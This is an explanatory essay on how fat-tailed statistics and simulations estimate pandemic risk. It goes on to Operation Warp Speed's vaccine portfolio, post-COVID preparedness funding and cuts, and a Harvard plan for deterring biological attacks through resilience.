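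Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated α at 0.71 for epidemics. With that value, making x ten times larger multiplies the chance by 10^(−0.71), or 0.195, so an event ten times larger is only about five times rarer. Each tenfold step in size therefore adds about twice as much expected harm as the step before, because ten times the harm occurs about a fifth as often.

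The table applies this rule to 1,000 imaginary epidemics that each kill at least 10,000 people.

| Deaths in one epidemic | Number of epidemics | Deaths from all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 805 | 23 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 157 | 45 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 31 | 88 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 6 | 172 million |

The six epidemics in the last row kill more people than the 993 above them combined, and one or two others would kill over 100 million each. Someone who had seen only a few dozen of these epidemics would probably have missed the deadliest ones.

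The average harm is finite only when α is above 1. When α is exactly 1, each tenfold increase in event size adds the same expected harm. At or below 1, the total keeps growing as larger events are included. When α is 2, an event ten times larger is 100 times rarer, so each tenfold increase adds only a tenth as much expected harm as the last.

Deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders have a thin tail. One person's fall doesn't cause others, so the yearly total stays close to its average, whereas each person infected in an epidemic can infect several more. In an exponential distribution, which is a simple thin-tailed pattern, if one event in ten exceeds a certain size, only one in ten billion exceeds ten times that size. With an α of 0.71, about one in 50 would. Cirillo and Taleb complain that journalists and policymakers often compare the two kinds of risk by their past averages, which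 makes a reasonable fear of epidemics look like paranoia.

### An average that seems to be infinite

Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than about 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. A few events raise the average that far above the median. The Black Death accounts for almost two-fifths of the deaths in the sample. Together with the plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the influenza of 1918, it accounts for nearly three-quarters.

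They describe the tail with a parameter ξ (xi), which is one divided by α. The average is finite only if ξ is below 1. They estimated ξ at 1.62, equivalent to an α of about 0.62, a slightly fatter tail than Marani and colleagues found. A second test, which doesn't depend on fitting a curve, also suggested that the average is infinite. If it were finite, the largest epidemic's share of all deaths should shrink towards zero as the list grows, but in their data it doesn't.

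The average can't be infinite, because no disease can kill more people than there are. But no recorded epidemic has come near that limit, so a curve fitted directly to the death tolls doesn't account for it and gives some probability to a pandemic that kills 100 billion people.

To repair this, they stretched the scale. Leaving out a small adjustment for the minimum size of an epidemic, the formula is:

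stretched toll = −H × ln(1 − Y/H)

Y is the actual death toll, H is the world population (7.7 billion in 2020) and ln is the natural logarithm. Stretching barely changes the toll of any epidemic in the record. The Black Death's toll, for example, rises from 137.5 million to about 138.7 million. The toll of a pandemic that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.85 billion to 5.3 billion, and that of one that killed everybody would become infinite. The stretched tolls have no upper limit, so a curve without a limit suits them. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the curve to these tolls and then reversed the stretching, which produces a finite average.

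For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, this average is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the sample. For epidemics of all sizes, it is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the sample. The sample averages are lower because 72 epidemics are unlikely to include the worst that could happen.

The tail estimate is based on the 25 epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, and the standard error of ξ is 0.52. A rough 95 percent range for ξ runs from 0.6 to 2.6. The true value could therefore be below 1, which would make the average finite, and the paper acknowledges that more data might show this. But the variance, which measures how widely death tolls scatter, is infinite when ξ exceeds 0.5. The whole range is above 0.5, so averages from small samples would be unreliable even if the true average were finite.

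They also checked whether bad data could have produced the result. They made 10,000 copies of the list, changing each death toll at random by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 with up to seven epidemics missing. ξ stayed above 1. This is a weak test, since their own range for 1918 runs from 17 million to 100 million deaths. They report that the conclusion also holds in a harder test, which uses the lowest or highest estimate for every epidemic.

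None of these checks accounts for unrecorded epidemics. Of the 25 largest epidemics in the data, 12 began after 1800 and 13 in the 22 centuries before. The world had more people after 1800, but missing records probably explain much of the imbalance. The missing records matter less for the shape of the tail, which depends on the relative sizes of epidemics, than for how often epidemics occur, which Cirillo and Taleb don't estimate.

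### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani and colleagues wanted to study epidemics that had run their course without effective medicine, so they left out diseases that are still spreading, such as HIV, and those that vaccines or treatments had stopped. They used only epidemics from 1600 to 1945, since it is hard to know how many ended after the Second World War. That left 395 epidemics. They had death tolls for 182, knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only the dates for the remaining 105.

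They measured each epidemic by its intensity:

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

COVID-19 had about 3.5 million reported deaths in its first 72 weeks, or roughly 2.5 million a year, which gives an intensity of 0.33 deaths per thousand people per year. The 1918 pandemic, which they took to have killed 32 million people, had an intensity of 5.7. They chose this measure because the rate of deaths determines how well hospitals can cope. Intensity also has no upper limit. A disease that killed everybody in six months would have an intensity of 2,000, so they didn't need Cirillo and Taleb's correction for an upper limit. But an epidemic that kills a million people a year for a decade has the same intensity as one that kills a million in a year and then stops.

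Most calculations of this kind assume that events arrive at a constant average rate, but the number of new epidemics in a year varied ninefold over the period. Marani and colleagues therefore used one fixed curve for the intensity of epidemics and let the number of epidemics vary. If the chance that one epidemic stays below a given intensity is P, the chance that all n of a year's new epidemics stay below it is P^n. They averaged P^n over 20-year periods, using the number of epidemics that began in each year. On their curve, a single epidemic has about a 0.35 percent chance of being as intense as the 1918 influenza, so a year with three new epidemics has about a 1 percent chance of such an event.

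At the rate of outbreaks around 1918, the return period of a pandemic that intense was 181 years. At the rate between 2000 and 2019, it was 879 years, with a 95 percent interval from 730 to 1,081. Both figures use the same curve for intensity, so the whole difference comes from the lower rate of outbreaks. A conventional calculation, which assumes a constant rate, gives 235 years.

The estimate for today greatly understates the risk if outbreaks are becoming more frequent. Other researchers found that new infectious diseases emerged at an increasing rate between 1940 and 2000, partly because people were changing the environment. Marani and colleagues consider a tripling of the rate consistent with those findings, and it would cut the return period to 292 years.

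### The 2023 correction

Marani and colleagues first published different numbers. In August 2021 they put the return period of a 1918-scale pandemic at 400 years. In March 2023 PNAS published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), which raised the figure to 879 years. According to the web page for the data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), revised code "corrects an error".

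The corrected estimate is far outside the original 95 percent interval of 332 to 489 years. Marani and colleagues calculated that interval by randomly varying the historical death tolls, so it allowed for errors in the data but not for a mistake in the code.

The figure people are most likely to remember is 38 percent, the original article's estimate of the chance of living through a different kind of pandemic over a 100-year lifetime. That pandemic is one like COVID-19 with no effort to stop it, which would have been less than half as intense as the 1918 pandemic. The corrected figure is 17 percent, or 44 percent if diseases emerge three times as often, but 38 percent still appears in the corrected article's summary box.

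That box also describes the event as a pandemic similar to COVID-19, but the calculation was for a much worse one. Marani and colleagues assumed that COVID-19 would have been eight times as intense without countermeasures, because modelling suggested that deaths in some countries could have been up to eight times higher. The study they cite for this is about Italy, so eight is probably a high estimate for the whole world. For COVID-19 at the intensity they measured, the corrected return period is 129 years, or about a 54 percent chance in 100 years.

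### One hundred thousand versions of next year

Madhav and colleagues argue in the fourth edition of *Disease Control Priorities* that history is too small a sample to show what could happen. They use a method that insurers apply to earthquakes and floods. Each simulation starts with one person infected by a new virus. The virus's ability to spread and kill comes from a range based on past outbreaks, and the computer tracks it through thousands of local populations linked by flights and commuting. Governments respond faster in well-prepared countries, and in some simulations a vaccine becomes available.

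The simulations still rely on history for the frequency of outbreaks. The technical annexes in Disease Control Priorities' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* give the assumptions for each type of virus: on average, influenza pandemics begin about every 30 years and outbreaks of new viruses like SARS about every nine. The result is a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, each an alternative version of next year.

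For respiratory diseases, the catalogue gives these chances, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Deaths worldwide | Chance in any year | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3 percent | 80 percent |
| At least 10 million | 4.2 percent | 66 percent |
| At least 25 million | 2.6 percent | 48 percent |
| At least 100 million | 0.6 percent | 14 percent |

An ordinary year does not resemble the average of 2.5 million deaths a year, because the 1.4 percent of simulated outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people cause 68 percent of all the deaths. About half of the simulated outbreaks are tiny, killing 120 people on average.

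Between 8 million and 80 million deaths, the simulated tail is about as fat as the historical ones. A pandemic that kills more than 80 million people is between five and six times rarer than one that kills more than 8 million, which corresponds to an α of about 0.75. Further out, the tail gets thinner because the number of people who can be infected is limited and simulated governments try to stop the virus. The 100-year pandemic kills 68 million people and the 1,000-year pandemic kills 220 million, so an event ten times rarer is only about three times larger. As a result, pandemics with more than 200 million deaths contribute 18 percent of the average death toll, less than the 27 percent from those with 100 million to 200 million.

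It is hard to know how much to trust the estimates for the largest pandemics because, as Madhav and colleagues point out, governments might impose mass quarantine or society might collapse. Their uncertainty intervals cover only the variation between batches of simulated years. They give no interval for the average of 2.5 million because it would look falsely precise.

An estimate from before COVID-19 shows how much the model matters. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) estimated that influenza pandemics would kill an average of 720,000 people a year. Madhav and colleagues, including Jamison, estimated 1.6 million a year for influenza alone. No influenza pandemic happened between the two estimates, but the newer one uses a different model, a larger population and corrections for unreported deaths. Outsiders can't easily check which change mattered most, because much of the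 newer model belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, which employs or has employed six of the paper's seven authors. Marani and colleagues, by contrast, have published their data and code.

### Was COVID-19 a once-in-a-century event?

In 2020, about 100 years after the 1918 pandemic, WHO called COVID-19 a once-in-a-century health crisis, and António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, called it a once-in-a-lifetime pandemic. But a single gap between two events is weak evidence of the average gap, and HIV/AIDS was also a very deadly pandemic in that period. Cirillo and Taleb list it with about 30 million deaths, more than WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths from COVID-19 up to 2023. HIV killed people over decades, so it never produced a sudden crisis like those of 1918 and 2020.

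Madhav and colleagues reject the description of COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century pandemic. They estimate that a pandemic at least as deadly has a 2 to 3 percent chance of occurring in any year, which means one every 33 to 50 years on average. The chance of another within 25 years is 40 to 53 percent. In their simulations, a once-in-a-century pandemic, with a 1 percent chance each year, kills 68 million people, about six times as many as they think COVID-19 killed directly in its first two years.

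Even 2 to 3 percent may understate the annual chance their model implies. The annexes in Disease Control Priorities show that this figure comes from comparing the 6.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths with a version of the catalogue that includes only the deaths countries would have reported. The main results count every direct death. Madhav and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 directly killed 11 million to 12 million people by the end of 2021. In the full catalogue, a pandemic of that size has about a 4 percent chance each year, or a return period of roughly 25 years.

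The past century gives some reason to doubt estimates this high. No respiratory pandemic between 1920 and 2019 was as deadly as COVID-19, even after adjusting those of 1957 and 1968 for population growth. If the annual chance of such a pandemic had been 2 to 3 percent throughout, the chance of going 100 years without one would have been only 5 to 13 percent. At 4 percent a year, it would have been under 2 percent. The world may have been lucky, the risk may have been lower for most of that time and risen since, or the model may produce too many large pandemics. With Marani and colleagues' return period of 129 years, the chance of a century without such a pandemic is about 46 percent.

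### Why the calculations disagree

| | Cirillo and Taleb | Marani and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 72 epidemics, 429 BC to 2020 | 395 epidemics, 1600 to 1945 | Simulated influenza and coronavirus outbreaks |
| Measure | Total deaths | Deaths per thousand people per year | Total deaths |
| Medicine and response | Whatever existed at the time | No vaccines or effective treatments | Vaccines and public health measures |
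| α | 0.62 | 0.71 | About 0.75, then higher |
| Return period of COVID-19 | No estimate | 129 years | 33 to 50 years |
| Return period of 1918 | No estimate | 879 years | Roughly 300 years |

Marani and colleagues put the 1918 death toll at 32 million, about 1.8 percent of the world population, which is equivalent to 140 million people in 2020. In the simulations, a pandemic expected once in 200 years kills 110 million people and one expected once in 333 years kills 150 million, so 140 million deaths corresponds to a return period of about 300 years. If the 1918 pandemic killed 50 million, as Johnson and Mueller estimated, the equivalent is 210 million deaths and the return period is about 900 years. Uncertainty about the 1918 death toll can therefore triple the estimated return period.

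Differences in medicine cannot explain why Madhav and colleagues find severe pandemics more common, because their simulations include vaccines and organised responses, which should make large death tolls rarer than in a record that ends in 1945.

The number of outbreaks is a better explanation. With three times as many outbreaks, Marani and colleagues get an average of 292 years between pandemics as severe as 1918, almost the same as the simulations. Their figure for pandemics as severe as COVID-19 would fall to about 43 years, also within the simulated range. So most of the disagreement could come from how often new diseases start to spread rather than how bad they get.

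Some of that agreement is probably accidental, because the two groups measure different things. The match for COVID-19 also depends on using reported deaths. Using WHO's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths over two years would raise COVID-19's intensity from 0.33 to about 0.95. That roughly doubles the return period on Marani and colleagues' curve, to around 270 years. A fuller count in the simulations gives about 25 years. But historical death tolls are often too low too, so it isn't clear that a modern, corrected count should be placed on a curve made from old, uncorrected ones.

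The estimates also depend on which diseases are included. The two deadliest epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list, the Black Death and the plague of Justinian, were both plague, a bacterial disease. Madhav and colleagues exclude bacterial diseases because treatments exist. Their respiratory estimates cover only influenza and coronaviruses. The record from 1600 to 1945 includes many epidemics of other diseases that stayed in one region and killed a small share of the world's people. Some of those might have spread much further if people had been travelling by air.

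Cirillo and Taleb's result allows only a crude estimate of average deaths per year. Twelve epidemics since 1800 passed their threshold of 200,000 deaths, about one every 18 years. At 20.1 million deaths each, that comes to 1.1 million deaths a year, which falls between the figures of Fan and colleagues and those of Madhav and colleagues.

### Poor records and a changed world

The most common objection to using old epidemics is that nobody counted the dead properly. The size of the error varies with the period, and it can bias the tail in either direction. Chroniclers may have exaggerated famous disasters, which would make the tail look too fat, while small outbreaks are missing from the record. Marani and colleagues changed their death tolls at random by up to 50 percent, a tougher test than Cirillo and Taleb's 20 percent, and found much the same curve. But random changes tend to cancel out,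 so this test doesn't show how much the curve would shift if chroniclers consistently exaggerated the largest epidemics.

Changed conditions are a more serious problem, because better records wouldn't solve it. Smallpox killed perhaps 5 million to 8 million people in Mexico in 1520, when nobody there had been exposed to it before. No population that large is now so isolated from the rest of the world's infections. Medicine has also changed the odds. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that a 1918-type pandemic in 2015 would have killed 21 million to 33 million people. If it had killed the same share of the population as in 1918, even by a low estimate, the toll would have been about 80 million. "Another 1918" can therefore mean the same virus or the same share of deaths, and the same virus would kill far fewer people.

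Other changes have made the world more vulnerable. In 2003 one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people with SARS, and six of them took international flights. Outbreaks began within days in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. No epidemic before 1945 could have spread that quickly between continents.

Madhav and colleagues studied dangerous outbreaks of animal viruses in people since 1970 and found that the tail of the fitted distribution became longer and heavier as they added more recent years. This may be because outbreaks are getting worse, or because a longer record is more likely to include rare large events even if the risk never changes. They think both explanations are probably true, but the data can't show how much each contributes.

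The trend in annual risk makes a considerable difference over 25 years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people in that time is 66 percent. According to the annexes, it would be 57 percent if the annual risk fell by 2 percent each year and 88 percent if it rose by 5 percent each year. These calculations don't allow for a sudden change, such as a new technology that prevents most outbreaks or one that causes them.

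Madhav and colleagues call their estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year a lower bound because it leaves out diseases unknown to science, deaths after a virus becomes endemic, and accidental and deliberate releases. These omissions do lower the total, but their estimate of the deaths they did simulate could still be too high. Past frequencies are least useful for estimating the risk of deliberate attacks, which may involve pathogens that have never caused a natural outbreak.

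## Operation Warp Speed and the money for preparedness since

In 1976 American officials decided to make a vaccine and to give it to the public at the same time, but in 2020 their successors made these decisions separately. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defence departments, paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines during the trials, but nobody outside the trials would get a vaccine unless regulators authorised it. The programme was a form of insurance, and it proved worthwhile within a year. Governments have been much less willing to buy such insurance before a pandemic starts.

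### Factories before trial results

Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more, partly because companies wait for one stage to succeed before paying for the next. A production line for a vaccine that fails is mostly wasted money. In a pandemic, though, months of delay can do far more harm than losing that money. Warp Speed therefore used at-risk investment, in which the government pays for production before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

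The Trump administration announced the programme on 15 May 2020, with a goal of 300 million vaccine doses, the first to be ready by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that officials wanted candidates that could enter large trials by November 2020 and yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They chose six candidates, based on three technologies. Two used messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making one protein from the virus. Two used a different, harmless virus, called a viral vector, to deliver the instructions. The other two contained the protein itself, the only one of the three technologies with a record in licensed vaccines.

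The contracts and early results come from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

| Company | Technology | Contract value | Doses ordered | Position on 1 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $5.97 billion | 300 million | Authorised, 95 percent effective |
| Moderna | mRNA | $5.89 billion | 300 million | Authorised, 94.5 percent effective |
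| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | 100 million | Authorised, 72 percent effective |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 300 million | Late trials, 70 percent effective |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | Late trials, 95.6 percent effective |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.07 billion | 100 million | Early trials |

The contracts add up to about $18 billion. The doses would have covered 650 million people, roughly twice the American population, so the government would have had far more than it needed if every candidate had succeeded. It bought the extra doses as insurance against some candidates failing. American regulators never authorised a vaccine from the AstraZeneca and Sanofi/GSK contracts, worth $3.3 billion together, although the United States gave AstraZeneca doses to other countries.

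Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. The federal government ordered doses from Pfizer but did not fund its vaccine's development, so Pfizer's speed is weaker evidence than Moderna's that Operation Warp Speed worked.

Production went less well. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal. They were short of factories and trained staff, and some waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. By then money was not the main constraint. GAO's *The Funding* reports that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

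### Several candidates and the failures they share

If each of six vaccine candidates has a 30 percent chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all six fail is 0.7 to the sixth power, or 12 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 88 percent.

However, vaccines that use the same technology can fail for the same reason. Suppose a technology has a 50 percent chance of working against the new virus, and if it works, each candidate using it has a 60 percent chance of success. Each candidate still has a 30 percent chance overall, but if all six use that technology, there is about a 50 percent chance that all of them fail.

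| Number of candidates | Chance of at least one success, if failures are unrelated | If all use one technology | If spread evenly over three technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 percent | 47 percent | 66 percent |
| 6 | 88 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| 12 | 99 percent | 50 percent | 87 percent |

Going from six candidates to twelve within one technology barely raises the chance of success, but spreading the original six over three technologies raises it from 50 to 80 percent.

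Glennerster, Che and colleagues make a similar calculation for real vaccines in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, published in a World Bank volume. They took six candidates that were in final trials by August 2020, a slightly different group from Warp Speed's. Using a model, they estimated that four of them each had a 29 percent chance of success and the two mRNA candidates each had 22 percent. If failures had been unrelated, the chance of at least one success would have been about 85 percent. Allowing for shared failures, it was 73 percent. A buyer who could afford only four vaccines could raise the chance of at least one success from 63 to 66 percent by replacing one of the four likelier candidates with an mRNA vaccine.

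mRNA then produced the first two American vaccines. This doesn't prove that 22 percent was too low, since unlikely things happen, but a buyer who had backed only the favourites would have missed both.

The last candidate in the group of six added just 3 percentage points, but it could still be good value. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented over 14 million deaths in their first year, which they value at more than $18 trillion. One percentage point of that is $180 billion, several times what Warp Speed had committed by March 2021. This comparison overstates the programme's value, because vaccines developed in other countries would have prevented some of those deaths anyway. Even so, the model implies that the average rich country should have backed about 18 candidates, though officials might have struggled to manage that many or to find enough room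 in large trials.

### What capacity would be worth before a pandemic

After COVID-19 was discovered, the world took about two years to produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of its people. Most of that time was spent increasing production, not inventing or approving vaccines. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates the value of building much of that capacity in advance. The programme it considers would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to maintain. With this programme, and more capacity added once a pandemic began, the world could vaccinate 70 percent of its people in six months, about seven months sooner than otherwise.

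They began with the corrected curve of Marani and colleagues, which in their version gives a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 about once in 105 years. To estimate the losses from pandemics of each size, they valued each death at $1.3 million and added lost economic output and the earnings that children lose when schools close. The expected loss averages $712 billion a year, and deaths account for 73 percent of it.

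Finally, they estimated how much of the loss faster vaccination would prevent in the next pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19. They assumed a 20 percent chance that no vaccine would work, and that vaccines could prevent only half of the harm because treatments might prevent some of it and some people would refuse vaccination.

| Expected value in today's money | With advance capacity | Without it | Difference |
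|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Harm prevented | $785 billion | $246 billion | $539 billion |
| Net benefit | $735 billion | $231 billion | $504 billion |

The additional spending returns about fifteen times its cost. A programme half the size would still gain $303 billion, or 60 percent of the full benefit, because the first factories add the most benefit.

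The estimated gain depends more on whether the most severe pandemics are included than on the disputed frequency of pandemics. If pandemics are half as common as Glennerster and colleagues assume, the gain falls to $293 billion. If they are twice as common, which is closer to the simulations of Madhav and colleagues, it rises to $749 billion. The main estimate leaves out any pandemic more intense than the highest estimate for 1918. Without that limit, the gain is $1.26 trillion.

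A country could benefit without waiting for others to join. If each acted alone, the United States would gain an estimated $61 billion and Brazil $15 billion.

### Discounting, waste and idle factories

The costs start now and the benefits may be decades away, so the programme's estimated value depends on how much less a future dollar counts than a present one, which economists express as a yearly discount rate. At the 4 percent that Glennerster and colleagues use, $100 of damage in 30 years counts as $31 today. At 2 percent it counts as $55, and at 6 percent as $17. The programme's gain is just over $1 trillion at 2 percent and $328 billion at 6 percent, so a high rate weakens the case for it but doesn't overturn it.

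A more practical worry is waste, since the factories might stand idle for decades or better technology might make them obsolete. The estimate allows for 8 percent of the capacity to wear out each year. It also assumes that owners recover 70 percent of the cost by renting the capacity out for ordinary vaccines between pandemics, which is why the costs in the table are lower than the initial $60 billion. That much rental income seems optimistic for a programme so much larger than normal demand. Reworking the formula with no rent adds roughly $100 billion to the costs and leaves a gain of about $400 billion.

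Idle capacity may also fail when people need it. The American company Emergent BioSolutions held a contract to keep capacity in reserve, but contamination at its plant spoiled Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2021. Glennerster and colleagues propose paying owners to keep reserve lines busy with other vaccines, so that staff stay in practice and faults show up early.

Another objection is that the pandemic in the model ends once 70 percent of people are vaccinated, whereas COVID-19 vaccines saved many lives but didn't stop the virus from spreading. If vaccines could prevent only 30 percent of the harm, the gain would be $288 billion.

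Each of these tests changes one assumption, but several could be wrong at once. Multiplying the reductions for rarer pandemics, less useful vaccines and a 6 percent discount rate suggests that roughly $100 billion of the gain would remain. These calculations are crude, and the estimate of lost output, for example, comes from a line fitted to five past outbreaks. But they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for doing nothing to be the better choice.

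Even so, vaccine factories may not be the best use of the money. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the success of countries such as Japan against COVID-19 to early action, isolation of infected people, quarantine, and support for people who had to stay at home. These measures work before any vaccine exists, and would still help if every vaccine candidate failed.

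### What governments built

The most ambitious goal to come out of the pandemic is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 backed in June 2021. Ghani's *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness* describes the aim as having a safe, effective and accessible vaccine within 100 days of recognising a dangerous new pathogen. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The main method for going faster is to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance.

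The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities set up in 2017 after the West African Ebola epidemic, leads the work. It asked for $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its summit in March 2022. Even if the work fully succeeded, only the first doses would come sooner, and most of the world would still have to wait unless more factories were built.

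Some governments have paid manufacturers to keep vaccine capacity in reserve. Glennerster and colleagues report that Germany signed contracts with five manufacturers in 2022 to keep production lines ready for several kinds of vaccine. In 2023 the European Union reserved capacity for 325 million doses a year, at an annual cost of €160 million. At two doses per person, a year's output would cover little more than a third of the EU's population, far below the 70 percent in six months that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan propose.

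The World Bank has hosted a Pandemic Fund for poorer countries since 2022. It started with about $2 billion. The World Bank and WHO had estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion in international funding every year.

The largest diplomatic result is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force, and countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Poorer countries want that access guaranteed because in 2021 they shared data and then waited for doses.

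Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but in September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some delegates told Ramakrishnan there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. One of the agreement's architects took the opposite view that month in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

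Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both halves of the bargain (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)), but the talks produced no final text. The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Dozens of countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

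### What they cut or never funded

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. Within months, negotiators in Congress had cut the amount in the president's main spending bill to a few billion dollars, and the Senate never passed that bill. The yearly budget of HERA, the health emergency authority that the European Union created in 2021, fell from about €1.3 billion in 2022 to about €360 million in 2025.

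Some vaccine manufacturing capacity left over from COVID-19 also disappeared. At their peak, factories made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month. Glennerster and colleagues wrote in 2023 that owners were shutting some production lines or converting them to other uses as demand fell.

On 5 August 2025 the US health department announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million, at BARDA, the agency that had handled much of Warp Speed's funding. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. The protection of COVID-19 mRNA vaccines against infection did fade as the virus changed, but they continued to prevent many deaths.

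Three months before the decision, the department had announced a similar sum for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, so it was also changing which technology it backed. Inactivated-virus vaccines are an established technology and a reasonable part of a portfolio, but concentrating on them brings back the risk that the vaccines could all fail for the same reason. It may also slow the response. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan assume that a factory can switch from one mRNA vaccine to another in two months, compared with six for other kinds.

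In January 2025 President Trump also ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. Without the United States, the agreement would cover much less of the world's vaccine production.

### Panic, neglect and political incentives

Many public health experts describe this history as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend freely during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, calls the cycle entrenched and attributes it partly to the belief that COVID-19 was a once-in-a-century event.

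HERA's shrinking budget and the closed mRNA lines fit the description, but other cases don't. Congress dropped most of the $65 billion plan while COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans on many days, so nobody had forgotten what a pandemic was like. Even at the height of the alarm in 2020, economists advising governments met resistance when they recommended that rich countries spend at least $100 billion on vaccine capacity. One of them recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that "everywhere we went we were faced with sticker shock". Governments in a panic seem to spend on the current emergency and much less on preparing for the next one. The cancellations of August 2025 had a different cause, the health secretary's objection to the technology itself.

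Politicians have a reason to put off preparation. The formula in Glennerster, Snyder and Tan implies about a 6 percent chance that a pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19 will start during a four-year presidential term. A president who builds the factories has to spend the money now, and the term will probably end without such a pandemic. In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a similar pattern in American natural disasters. Voters rewarded presidents' parties for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

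Some efforts have lasted anyway. South Korea built up its laboratories after its 2015 MERS outbreak and used them in January 2020. CEPI has operated for almost a decade, including three years before COVID-19. The European Union's programme of reserved factories is small, but multi-year contracts fund it, so its supporters don't have to win the argument for it again whenever memory of the last pandemic fades.

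## A Harvard plan for engineered pathogens and what it takes from COVID-19

Governments designed most of the preparations described so far for natural outbreaks. In August 2026 the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, published *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan that also covers accidents and attacks. The plan argues that enemies have less reason to attack a country that can detect an attack quickly, identify the attacker and limit the damage. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the work, was President Biden's homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025. Much of the plan's evidence comes from the American experience of COVID-19.

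### How resilience could deter an attack

Governments usually try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate (deterrence by punishment) or by trying to stop an enemy from getting a weapon or achieving anything with it (deterrence by denial). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think these are not enough for biological weapons, because a government may not know whether there was an attack or who was responsible, and the attacker may be a small group rather than a state.

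They therefore emphasise resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover quickly. An attacker who expects to do little harm has less to gain. Sherwood-Randall puts this as "The juice isn't worth the squeeze" in Goldsmith's *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*.

*Total Defense for an Era of Total War*, a 2026 essay, traces the idea of deterrence by resilience to the Biden administration's 2022 defence strategy. In *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, Parthemore and Weber (2021) warned that hostile powers might take a new interest in such weapons after watching the American response to COVID-19. Resilience is close to the deterrence by denial in their title, since an enemy who can do little harm gains little of what it wanted from an attack.

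An example with invented numbers shows which attackers this might work on. In this example, an attacker values the harm from an attack at 100 points and counts the effort of carrying it out as a loss of 30. The government has a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker and can then impose a punishment that takes away 200 points, so the expected punishment is a loss of 40. Better attribution (working out who was responsible) would raise that chance to 50 percent, and resilience would halve the harm. The table shows the attacker's expected gain.

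| What the country has | Attacker who fears retaliation | Attacker who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +30 | +70 |
| Better attribution | −30 | +70 |
| Resilience | −20 | +20 |
| Both | −80 | +20 |

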